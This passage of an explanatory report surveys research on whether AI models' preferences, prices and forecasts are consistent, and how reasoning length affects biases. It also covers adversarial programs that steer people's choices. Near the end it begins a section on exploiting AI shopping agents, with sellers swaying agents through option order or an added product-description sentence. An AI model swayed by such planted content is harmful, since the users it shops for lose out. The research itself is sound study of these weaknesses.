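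The agent could notice the planted error by tracking how much each step changes its estimate. The fourteenth step normally changes the estimate by about 0.1, but after the planted error it changes it by 11. If tracking added 0.1 to the cost of every decision, it would be worthwhile once planted errors affected more than about one decision in 400. But the past rate of planted errors is a poor guide to the future rate, because adversaries may seek out an agent that doesn't check.

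Once the agent adjusts its budget, larger errors do little more damage. Making the planted error ten times as large adds only about ten steps, which use up 1 more unit of the agent's resources. A rival trying to waste those resources would do better to send many misleading problems than a single extreme one. Each planted error of 1,000 uses up about 2 extra units, so a hundred of them would use up about 200. The rival would gain only if it benefited from the agent's losses and could produce the problems using few resources of its own.

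Logical induction's guarantee, by contrast, covers every efficient trader, even those that seemed very unlikely beforehand, but it can allow very large losses.

### Programs that learn to steer people

An adversary doesn't need a theory of its target's biases if it has enough examples of the target's choices. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built such adversaries in three stages. First they trained a neural network to predict people's choices in an ordinary version of a task. Then they used trial and error to train a second program, the adversary, to steer the network's choices. Finally, they let the adversary set the conditions for new participants.

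In the first experiment, people chose repeatedly between two squares and earned a cent whenever the chosen square paid out. The adversary decided before each choice which squares would pay, and it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the task. It still got 157 people to choose its target square 70 percent of the time. In simulations, it rewarded the target when the person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to see them.

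In the second experiment, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and do nothing when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only when the rare symbols appeared and had no information about how each person was responding. People made an average of 11.7 errors over 350 trials with the adversary, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

The third was a game of trust with ten rounds. In each round, a person received 20 units and could invest any part of them with the adversary. The investment tripled, and the adversary decided how much to return. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a program that repaid random amounts. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another version to equalize the two sides' earnings, and it reduced the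 gap, so the same method can be used to help people.

The adversaries' success depended on which agent they were trained against. In the task with two squares, an adversary trained against a simple learning algorithm got that algorithm to choose the target square 73 percent of the time, but got the network that imitated people to choose it only 58 percent of the time. The adversary trained on human choices reached only 55 percent against the algorithm. The 58 and 55 percent rates are only a little above the 50 percent expected by chance.

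These results don't show that the participants had inconsistent preferences or beliefs. Someone who assumed that each square gave rewards at a steady rate could sensibly choose the one that had given more. The adversary could exploit that assumption even if the person's beliefs were consistent, which supports Bales's point that consistency protects an agent from only some kinds of exploitation. Dezfouli and colleagues leave the connection with traditional cognitive biases to future research.

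The neural networks had also learned from people playing ordinary versions of the tasks, so their predictions might fail if people realized they were facing an adversary and changed how they played. In the task with two squares, people could defend themselves by tossing a coin before each choice, even without knowing the adversary's strategy. They would then pick the target half the time and collect 25 of the 50 rewards on average, however the adversary had arranged them.

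## How consistent are the preferences and beliefs of current AI models?

Large AI models rarely produce cycles (choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A) when they choose between simple outcomes two at a time, but they do much worse on other tests. Their choices often change with the order of the options, the prices they give are inconsistent, and they don't do better work for outcomes they rank highly. Most of the evidence concerns language models. A model's "preference" here means only a tendency to choose one thing over another, whether or not the model wants anything.

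### From choices to utilities

Researchers can ask a language model the same question thousands of times without it remembering its earlier answers. The usual test has four steps:

1. Show the model two outcomes and tell it to answer only "A" or "B".
2. Repeat the question with the order swapped, and record how often the model picks each outcome.
3. Find the utilities that best predict the choices, and check them on pairs left out of the fitting.
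4. Count how many sets of three outcomes form a cycle.

A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in 25 percent of these triples. A model that follows a ranking in each choice with probability q would produce cycles in a fraction q × (1 − q) of them, which is about 1 percent when q is 0.99.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ran this test on 23 models with 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They assumed that each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average, so a model picks x over y with probability

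Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)).

Here μ and σ² are the average and variance of an outcome's utility, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. If the averages are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model picks the outcome with the higher average 84 percent of the time.

Preference cycles became much rarer as models grew, and made up less than 1 percent of triples in the largest. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices better, and these models valued gambles closer to their expected utility. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge with scale. Some of the values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

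This method averages over both orders of the options, so it can hide the effect of order. A model that always answers "A", for example, picks each outcome half the time, so it looks indifferent rather than inconsistent.

Hyperbolic discounting also described larger models' choices about money better than smaller models' choices. People who discount this way often abandon plans to wait. But one option in the experiment was always $1,000 immediately, so the results don't show whether a model would plan to wait for a larger payment and then change its choice.

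### Order effects and unwanted options

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. Some tasks were questions like those on Quora, and others came from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. On the Quora questions, more capable models produced fewer preference cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. The correlation was −0.67, which leaves more than half of the variation between models unexplained.

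Part of the trend comes from position bias, the tendency to pick whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second. Llama 3.3 70B had the strongest bias, favouring the first of two professional tasks by 257 to 1. Wang and colleagues put the options in random order and counted cycles in the raw choices, so a strong position bias made a model's choices almost random. Without the most biased models, the correlation was −0.60 on the Quora questions but only −0.25 on the professional tasks, which could easily be chance with 13 models.

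Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered figures, because a model whose choices depend on the order of the options is incoherent. This is a fair way to measure consistency, but the figures don't show how much of the improvement comes from more coherent values and how much from a weaker position bias. The bias itself matters for an AI agent that shops from a list, because a seller may control the order.

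Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave 12 models choices between investments, each described by its expected return and its risk. They required single-token answers and corrected the results for position bias. When two of a model's choices implied a ranking of three investments, the third choice agreed with it 96 to 100 percent of the time for 11 of the models, and 86 percent of the time for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Random choices would agree half the time. No model preferred an investment with both a lower return and a higher risk. But this test is fairly easy, because a model can pass it with one simple rule, such as subtracting a penalty for risk from the return.

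The models did worse when Buchanan and Foster added a third investment that was worse than the other two, which shouldn't change the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. A score of 1 means the odds stayed the same, and 0.5 means they changed threefold. Average scores ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o at 0.30 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet at 0.50. A threefold change doesn't reverse a strong preference, since a model whose odds fall from 9:1 to 3:1 still picks the same investment 75 percent of the time, down from 90. When the odds are nearly even, the same change can reverse the model's usual choice.

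Buchanan and Foster also trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B to have particular attitudes to risk, and to ignore the order of the options and the unwanted third investment. When the two investments were identical, both versions chose each label almost equally often, and their score for this rose from 0.84 to 0.99. The trained models used no more computation per answer, so the original order effect was not an unavoidable result of limited computation, at least for this task. But in the more risk-averse version, the score for ignoring the third investment fell to 0.80, and agreement with the implied ranking fell from 99 to 96 percent.

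### One ranking or several?

A model whose choices vary may be following one ranking imperfectly or switching between rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested these two explanations on seven models with four questions: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life.

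If a model ranks A above B and B above C, and every item's utility is equally noisy, it should pick A over C at least as often as it picks A over B or B over C. In nearly every case, the models broke this rule more often than chance would explain, even when the wording and order of the questions stayed the same.

A model with a single ranking can break this rule if the utilities of some items vary more than those of others, as the formula used by Mazeika and colleagues allows. If A's utility is the highest on average but varies a lot, while B's and C's hardly vary, the model might pick B over C almost every time but A over C only 75 percent of the time.

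This objection doesn't apply to Chawla and colleagues' clearest example. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. No set of average utilities can produce this cycle, however much the noise differs between items.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that such models switch between several consistent rankings. Switching can produce a cycle, as majority voting did for the board of three. If a model uses the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB a third of the time each, it will pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time.

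A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. The number of rankings varied widely. In the runaway car task, it took about five rankings to describe DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices and one to describe Gemma 4 31B's. But it also took almost five to describe OLMo 3 7B's choices when it compared the populations of American cities, where there is only one right answer, so different rankings don't necessarily reflect competing values. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the method found just one ranking, so switching between rankings can't explain any violations there.

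In November, Wasson, Song and colleagues found evidence against this explanation (*Do large language models rank moral values?*, 2026). They asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two moral violations was worse. Each model judged 12 sets of violations, all covering the same seven kinds, such as physical harm and disloyalty. The table shows how many of the 60 resulting sets of choices fitted each description.

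| Description | Sets that fitted |
|---|---|
| The model follows one ranking at least half the time in every pair | 36 |
| The model follows one ranking at least 90 percent of the time in every pair | 8 |
| The model switches between rankings | 13 |

The last description is harder to satisfy than the first because it restricts the exact probabilities. Any one ranking can contain at most two of "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". So if a model only switches between rankings, the probabilities of those three choices add up to at most 2. A model that picks A over B and B over C 95 percent of the time, but C over A 45 percent of the time, follows the ranking ABC more often than not on every pair. But its probabilities add up to 2.35, so no mixture of rankings can produce them.

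The models' choices were far from random, since coin tosses would fit the first description in only about 1 in 400 sets. GPT-5.2's choices fit it most often, in 10 of its 12 sets. But in 26 of 30 comparisons, showing the same violations in the opposite order changed the ranking or where the choices failed to fit a ranking.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models each fitted a single ranking. These four rankings were nearly the same, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. Gemini's averages even fitted a mixture of rankings, although none of its 12 separate sets did. Averages can therefore look much more consistent than the individual answers, and a user sees only one answer. All five models answered without reasoning first, so these results may not apply to models that do reason first.

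Another reason for the contrast with Mazeika and colleagues is that they counted cycles per triple, while a set of seven violations contains 35 triples and fails if any one of them is a cycle. If each triple had an independent 1 percent chance of being a cycle, about 30 percent of sets would fail. The 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* form more than 20 million triples, so even a 1 percent rate would mean about 200,000 cycles. Many of those would involve outcomes that the model values almost equally, so a trader could gain very little per round from them.

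### Prices that don't add up

A model can rank items without a cycle and still be inconsistent about how much more it values one than another, which creates a cycle in its preferences over items and money together. Suppose it values A at $10 more than B, B at $10 more than C, and A at $50 more than C. It will trade A for B plus $11, then B for C plus another $11. It will then pay $49 to get A back, which leaves it $27 poorer.

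Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested six models for conflicts of this kind in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave each model a description of a person's preferences and asked it two types of question about flights, apartments and hotels: the most the person would pay for an item, and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it exactly as good as another. If the person would pay at most $500 for one flight and $420 for another, and each costs $300, the better flight's price would have to rise by $80 to make the two equally good.

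Ford and colleagues averaged repeated answers to remove most of the random variation, then looked for the utilities that best matched all the averages. Large gaps remained, especially between answers to the two types of question.

The test assumes that the dollar value of an item doesn't depend on how much money the person has left, which is more plausible for a hotel room than for a year's rent. The models were estimating somebody else's preferences, so the results don't show that the models' own preferences are inconsistent. But many AI systems use such estimates to make decisions for people, and a program that relied on them might book a different flight depending on which type of question it asked the model.

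### Preferences that don't affect the work

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The utilities predicted 94.4 percent of the choices not used in the fitting. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund a specific outcome, such as saving lives in a certain country. Other language models judged the entries without seeing the outcomes at stake. The table shows how often the judges preferred the first entry in each comparison, excluding ties.

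| Comparison | First entry won |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Instruction to try hard, against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| Harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The second shows that the models could have written better entries, and the third shows that an outcome can affect their work. Models may do worse for a harmful cause because developers train them to avoid helping with harm.

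A single utility function could produce both the choices and the writing if the model treated the sponsor's offer as fiction, so this gap isn't necessarily a decision inconsistency. But it shows that utilities can predict one kind of choice very well without predicting how a model behaves elsewhere. Mazeika and colleagues found a closer match when models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. Naming a painting, though, is much more similar to choosing "A" or "B" than writing a better essay is.

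Mazeika and colleagues could also predict a model's utilities from its internal activity, with greater accuracy for larger models. The model therefore contains information about its choices, but it may not use that information when it sets a price or writes an essay. This may explain why a model can have very few cycles in simple choices and still fail the other tests.

*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared the principles that models endorse with their choices in specific scenarios. The probability of following a given principle differed between the two by an average of 37 percentage points in GPT-4.1 and 36 in Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some of these differences are reasonable, since a model may think it acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but not two lives to save five. Other comparisons pair two different questions, such as whether people care more about looks than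 money when they choose a partner and which of two people a fictional character likes. Wang and colleagues also object that the scenarios were hypothetical, so the models never had to act on their choices.

### Forecasts that guarantee a loss

Researchers can test a model's beliefs by asking for the probabilities of related events. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used ten checks, including these:

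- The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100 percent.
- Two wordings of the same question must get the same answer.
- If one event implies another, it can't be the more probable of the two.
- The probability of P, multiplied by the probability of Q if P happens, must equal the probability of both.

To compare failures on different checks, Paleka and colleagues calculated the guaranteed profit a trader could make from the model's forecasts. Their arbitrage measure treats each forecast as a price that the trader can change. A trader who moves a price from p to r receives ln(r ÷ p) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − r) ÷ (1 − p)) dollars if it doesn't, where a negative amount is a loss.

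Suppose a model gives each of two parties a 60 percent chance of winning an election that one of them must win. A trader who moves both prices from 60 to 50 percent loses 18 cents on the party that wins and gains 22 cents on the one that loses, making 4 cents whatever the result.

If a model gives an event a 50 percent chance and its opposite a 60 percent chance, a trader could exploit the inconsistency for a guaranteed profit of 1 cent, the smallest profit that Paleka and colleagues counted as a failure. Forecasts of 89 and 1 percent would guarantee about 6 cents, even though both pairs add up to a total that is 10 points off 100 percent. The measure penalizes errors near 0 and 100 percent more heavily because a forecaster who is nearly certain loses more by being wrong.

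The models tested were from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, and this link may still hold for newer models. For some checks on conditional probabilities, the correlation was above 0.9. Consistency checks could therefore help people judge forecasts about events that are years away.

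A forecaster that knew nothing and answered 50 percent to every question would still pass seven of the ten checks. It would fail the last check in the list, because half of 50 percent is 25 percent, not 50. That may be one reason the checks on conditional probabilities were better guides to accuracy.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to make forecasts more consistent by using more computation. Their program asked a model several related questions, then adjusted the model's forecasts as a trader would. The adjusted forecasts did better on the consistency checks the program used but not on others, and they were no more accurate.

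## Does more reasoning make AI models more consistent?

More reasoning makes AI models more accurate on many tasks, but it doesn't reliably make them more consistent. It has reduced some inconsistencies, such as those in GPT-5.4's values, and left others, such as anchoring, about as strong as before. Current models also show little sign of weighing the benefit of further thought against the computation it requires, so their remaining inconsistencies aren't necessarily the ones an optimal thinker would have.

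### How models decide how long to think

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers measure the length of this text in tokens (words or pieces of words). They usually train such models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) note in *Are More Tokens Rational?* that DeepSeek R1's training rewarded correct final answers. If the reward subtracts nothing for length, it does not discourage the model from continuing while more reasoning might help even slightly. This is like setting the cost of computation to zero in Lieder and Griffiths's formula.

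Whoever runs the model then makes this tradeoff by setting its reasoning budget. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chips for language models, OpenAI offers effort levels from "none" to "max" and charges for the reasoning tokens. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's effort setting goes from 25 to 100, its average score on eight benchmarks rises from 67.1 to 76.3 percent, and it uses about 2.5 times as many tokens. On a coding benchmark, GLM-5.3 solves 31.4 percent of tasks at high effort, using about 50,000 tokens per task, and 34.5 percent at maximum effort, using about 75,000. Each additional solved task therefore takes about 800,000 extra tokens, five times the average per solved task at high effort. The extra tokens may be justified for an important task, but the user has to choose the setting before knowing how hard the task is.

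Developers can also train a model to decide how long to reason. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained a small model to begin each response by choosing no thinking, short thinking or long thinking. The reward made each mode worthwhile at a different length. Average response length fell from 4,796 to 2,811 tokens, and the model was more accurate in the two shorter modes than in the long one, as expected if it had learned to use them for easy problems. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ROI-Reasoning*, trained models to predict how much reasoning a problem would take and to skip problems that weren't worth attempting. When several mathematics problems shared a tight token limit, these models scored up to five times as high as the same underlying model did with the best alternative method.

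### Do models spend computation well?

An agent that optimizes its own computation should think harder when more is at stake. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, tested whether seven models do this, using mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions. Each model saw all the questions and their point values, had one supply of reasoning tokens for the whole exam, and could answer the questions in any order. In one version, each question was worth a random number of points from 1 to 15.

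The number of points a question was worth had almost no effect on how many tokens the models spent on it, with a correlation of 0.00 on the shortest exams and 0.11 on the longest. Position mattered much more. Models mostly worked through the questions in the order given and spent less on later ones, with a correlation between position and tokens of −0.17 on the shortest exams and −0.48 on the longest. On exams of 20 questions, a preview version of DeepSeek-V4 Flash did substantial work on fewer than five and no reasoning on 69 percent. Telling models to plan their token budget made them spread it more evenly, but they still didn't spend more on the questions worth more points.

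Hu and colleagues reach the more favourable conclusion that resource rationality emerges without any reward for saving computation. They gave four models a list of variables and the results of some trials, and asked which two variables determined the outcome. A model could test every pair in turn, or go through the trials one by one and eliminate pairs that didn't fit. With few variables, the models mostly tested pairs. With more variables, they switched towards elimination, except on problems where each trial ruled out few pairs. The models also wrote more on harder problems.

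This shows that models adapt their methods to the problem, which is part of using computation well. But an agent that faced no penalty for computation would also write more when it had more pairs to check. Hu and colleagues didn't vary the penalty for thinking or the value of a correct answer, so we can't tell from their results whether the models weigh the two against each other. Fan and colleagues did vary the value, and found that the models barely responded.

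Models can also think for too long about a single question. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), the best budget ranged from about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems in a mathematics benchmark to 7,500 for the hardest. A version of DeepSeek R1 was right 54 percent of the time when it used 6,000 to 8,000 tokens, but 47 percent when it used 12,000 to 16,000. Accuracy fell almost as much when the experimenters forced the model to keep reasoning, so the fall is probably not mainly due to harder problems getting longer answers.

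Other measures of overthinking probably overstate how much reasoning is wasted. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) finds that models often reach a correct answer long before they stop. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) cuts the reasoning off at many points, has the model answer from each, and counts all reasoning after the first point of highest accuracy as overthinking. Both methods judge the reasoning in hindsight, using correct answers that the model doesn't have while it reasons, so some checking is worthwhile even when it doesn't change the answer.

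Some models have the opposite problem and abandon a promising approach too early. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites research by Wang and others in which models used 225 percent more tokens on wrong answers than on right ones and switched approach far more often. A model can therefore reason too briefly about each idea but too long overall. *MetaCtrl* (2026) describes overthinking as a failure of resource-rational metareasoning and proposes a separate controller that decides during the reasoning whether the model should continue, change direction or stop.

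AI agents that edit software also have to decide how much to read before acting. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (Yin and Feng, 2026) proposes that an agent estimate how large a task is, try the smallest plausible edit, and read more only if a test fails. In a simulation of 121 edits, this method cut costs by 85 percent compared with reading everything first. But Yin and Feng programmed the comparison agent to read everything, so the 85 percent doesn't measure how wasteful real agents are.

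They also asked GPT-4o to make five edits to a real software library of ten files, each under three sets of instructions. Even when told to read everything first, GPT-4o opened only one to four files on average. Their method used 18 percent fewer tokens than GPT-4o did under those instructions, and 4 percent fewer than a standard approach. This suggests that GPT-4o used slightly more tokens than it needed, though it is an old model and each combination of task and instructions had only three runs.

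### What more thinking could fix

Suppose two models estimate a quantity whose true value is 100. The first answers 90 or 110 at random, regardless of any anchor (a number shown before the question). The second always answers 80 after a low anchor and 120 after a high one, so no single probability assignment fits its answers to both versions of the question. Averaging many attempts would bring the first model's estimate close to 100 but leave the second's at 80 or 120, depending on the anchor.

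Random error and sensitivity to irrelevant details are therefore separate, and more reasoning could reduce one without reducing the other. The coherence of a model's values is also separate, because a model could be unaffected by every anchor and still have cyclic preferences. Wasson and colleagues point out that an agent whose choice varies from one occasion to the next isn't necessarily irrational. Researchers first have to decide how often it must choose an option for that to count as a preference.

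### Anchors and frames

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested whether irrelevant details lose their influence when models think for longer. The experiment used 30 business decisions, five for each of six biases. Each decision had a plain version and one with a manipulation, such as an irrelevant number or a description in terms of losses. Seven models answered each version ten times on a numbered scale. The experiment made 12,350 calls in total.

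The bias score is the change in the average answer between the two versions, divided by the length of the scale. A positive score means the average answer moved in the direction it typically moves in people. A score of 0.1 is a shift of one point on an 11-point scale.

Kraishan asked for different reasoning budgets but also recorded how many tokens the models actually used. The table shows the averages.

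| Model | Thinking off | Limit of 1,024 | Limit of 4,096 | Limit of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Not possible | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | Not possible | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

The limits are not a reliable measure of how much the models reasoned. GPT-5.1's amount of reasoning hardly changed between the second column and the last, although the limit was eight times as high, and DeepSeek R1 usually exceeded the lowest limit.

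No model's bias fell reliably as it used more tokens. The reasoning models were no less biased than similar models without reasoning, or the same model with reasoning turned off. Their average bias score, ignoring direction, was 0.03 higher, which could easily be chance.

Anchoring was the only bias in the human direction, with an average score of 0.16. Framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing project because of past investment) went in the opposite direction in all seven models. With five decisions per bias, only the framing reversal was statistically reliable.

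Some of these reversals may not be inconsistencies. Kraishan notes that an agent that maximized expected value would also produce the reversal on loss aversion, which had the largest average score, −0.59. If so, a large score there doesn't show that a model is inconsistent, and a model that reasoned better might score further from zero. Anchoring is a cleaner test because an irrelevant number gives the model no good reason to change its answer.

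Anchoring did seem to weaken when Kraishan told the models to restate every number in the question before answering. It fell on all five decisions, but by only about a tenth on average, and the reduction narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). If the reduction is real, it fits what Enke and colleagues suggested after their high-stakes experiment, that people need a better way of looking at a problem more than they need extra effort.

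These results cover a narrow range of reasoning lengths. Only Claude Haiku 4.5's thinking ranged from nothing to several hundred tokens, and no model averaged more than about 3,400 tokens on any decision. By comparison, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses 11,400 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition at its highest setting. The models also date from 2025. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) tested a newer one, Claude Opus 5, on choices between two options. Higher effort settings made it reason more often, but not for longer, and didn't weaken its tendency to favour an option because of its position. This result comes from one model and one wording.

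Reasoning models did better on framing in an earlier test. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) collected 2.8 million answers from 45 models to questions about eight biases, and scored each model by how often it avoided the biased answer. The table compares ordinary models with DeepSeek R1 versions of the same size and family.

| Family and size | Framing, ordinary | Framing, reasoning | Anchoring, ordinary | Anchoring, reasoning |
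|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 36% | 69% | 58% | 61% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 37% | 83% | 70% | 69% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 60% | 87% | 72% | 73% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 70% | 72% | 65% | 62% |

The reasoning versions resisted framing much better in the Qwen family and slightly better in the large Llama model, but anchoring hardly changed. Knipper and colleagues found no comparable gain on the other biases.

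The scoring explains part of the disagreement with Kraishan. Knipper and colleagues counted only errors in the same direction as human errors, so a model that overcorrected would pass their test and fail Kraishan's. The questions also differed. Knipper and colleagues illustrate framing with a choice between a surgeon with an 11 percent mortality rate and one with an 83 percent success rate. A model that reasons can convert the first figure into an 89 percent success rate and compare the two. Kraishan showed models only one version of each decision at a time, so they had no second version to compare. More reasoning steps help when the conflict is within the question, but they don't help a model detect a conflict with an answer it gave in another conversation.

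### More of a good thing

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether a model that prefers A to B still prefers A when A gets better. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best. The models then chose between each version and each of 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one, so a set of seven versions fails if the model does this.

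When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97 percent of the time on average, but only about 60 percent of the sets passed. A model might therefore choose an improved A over A, and A over B, but B over the improved A, which is a cycle.

The table shows what happened when Ajayi and colleagues turned reasoning on. The last two columns give the share of sets in which the model chose better versions significantly more often.

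| Model | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on | Clear upward trend, off | Clear upward trend, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% | 86% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% | 82% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% | 77% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 80% | 64% | 58% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 72% | 74% | 90% | 74% |
| GLM-4.5 | 80% | 71% | 79% | 76% |

Reasoning helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4. The smallest version with reasoning passed more often than the largest without it, and the middle version did best both with and without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than scale for coherence, but the evidence for reasoning depends heavily on the GPT-5.4 family. The gains were small for Claude Opus 4.6 and Nemotron 3 Super, and GLM-4.5 got worse.

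The test may also exaggerate the gains. A model that never chooses any of the seven versions passes, because its rate stays at zero. Never choosing them can be coherent when the other outcome is much better, but it makes the test easy to pass. In all six models, reasoning reduced the share of sets with a clear upward trend, so some of the improvement may come from models taking more extreme positions, which leaves fewer close comparisons to get wrong.

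Random variation probably doesn't explain most of the failures. Ajayi and colleagues used the setting that makes a model's choices most repeatable, and the models usually chose the same outcome nearly every time.

### Random error and the "hot mess"

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how a model's errors vary when it attempts the same question many times. They split the average error into two parts:

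error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the correct answer and the model's average answer, and variance measures how widely the model's answers spread around that average. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that answers 12 half the time and 14 the other half averages 13. Its squared bias is 9, its variance is 1 and its average squared error is 10. A model that answers 6 or 14 equally often has no bias, but its variance is 16.

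Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = total variance ÷ total error,

with both totals taken over all the questions. It is 10 percent for the first model and 100 percent for the second. Multiple-choice answers have no numerical average, so Hägele and colleagues used a version of the split for probabilities. Two other versions gave similar patterns.

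The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on programming tasks and on questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned longer and on programming tasks where they took more actions.

Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy general knowledge questions, but the same or higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. They still made fewer errors overall. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models came closer to the lowest point, but bias fell faster than variance as size increased, so error-incoherence rose.

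Critics objected that this isn't what people normally mean by incoherence. A model that makes one random mistake in a million answers has an error-incoherence of 100 percent, while a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer scores zero. The measure also doesn't compare answers to different questions, so it can't detect preference cycles or probabilities that don't add up correctly. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues specify that they measure what kind of errors a model makes, not how many. They suggest that future AI failures may look more like accidents than pursuit of a wrong goal, but the measure alone can't establish that.

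Another objection is that models reason for longer on harder questions, and the difficulty itself may make their answers vary. To address this, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into two groups at the median reasoning length. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was similar in both groups.

This rules out differences in difficulty between questions, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes the variation. A long argument may make more of the answers look plausible than a short one does. Or the model may write more on attempts where it happens to get confused, in which case the confusion would explain both the length and the variation.

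Changing the reasoning budget is a better test of cause and effect, because the experimenter decides which attempts get a larger one. Larger budgets made the models more accurate and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. This reduction was much smaller than the difference in error-incoherence between naturally short and long attempts. A larger budget therefore doesn't seem to make a model's errors more random, even though errors tend to be more random in unusually long attempts.

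Hägele and colleagues reduced random error much more by ensembling, which means averaging several independent attempts. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to group size, and bias stayed the same. If squared bias and variance each contribute 0.2 to an error of 0.4, averaging four attempts cuts the variance to 0.05 and the total error to 0.25, so error-incoherence falls from 50 to 20 percent.

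The same computation can also remove the effect of an irrelevant detail in the question if that detail varies between attempts. If 32 attempts all include the same misleading anchor, it will bias their average too. To cancel a preference for the first option, a user has to swap the options in half the attempts, as Mazeika and colleagues did, and this works only for irrelevant details the user has thought to vary. Neither repeating the question unchanged nor varying it is much use to an agent whose actions can't be undone, such as one that sends emails, because it can't act many times and average the results.

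## Have the biases of AI agents been exploited, and at what cost?

Researchers have exploited the biases of AI agents many times, mostly in experiments. Sellers in mock markets won sales by answering first, by appearing in the right place on a page or by adding a sentence to a product description. In one test, such a sentence was worth about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones. In the board game Go, adversaries that lose to amateurs have beaten programs far stronger than any person. Most of these weaknesses look like accidents of training or plain errors rather than sensible ways to save computation. The shopping studies measure potential gains rather than real sellers' earnings.

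### Taking the first offer

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which some AI agents shop for customers and others represent restaurants or contractors. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The shopping agent is told to find the cheapest business that meets every requirement. It searches, exchanges messages with businesses, receives offers and pays for one. The customers, businesses and money are invented, but the agents run on real language models.

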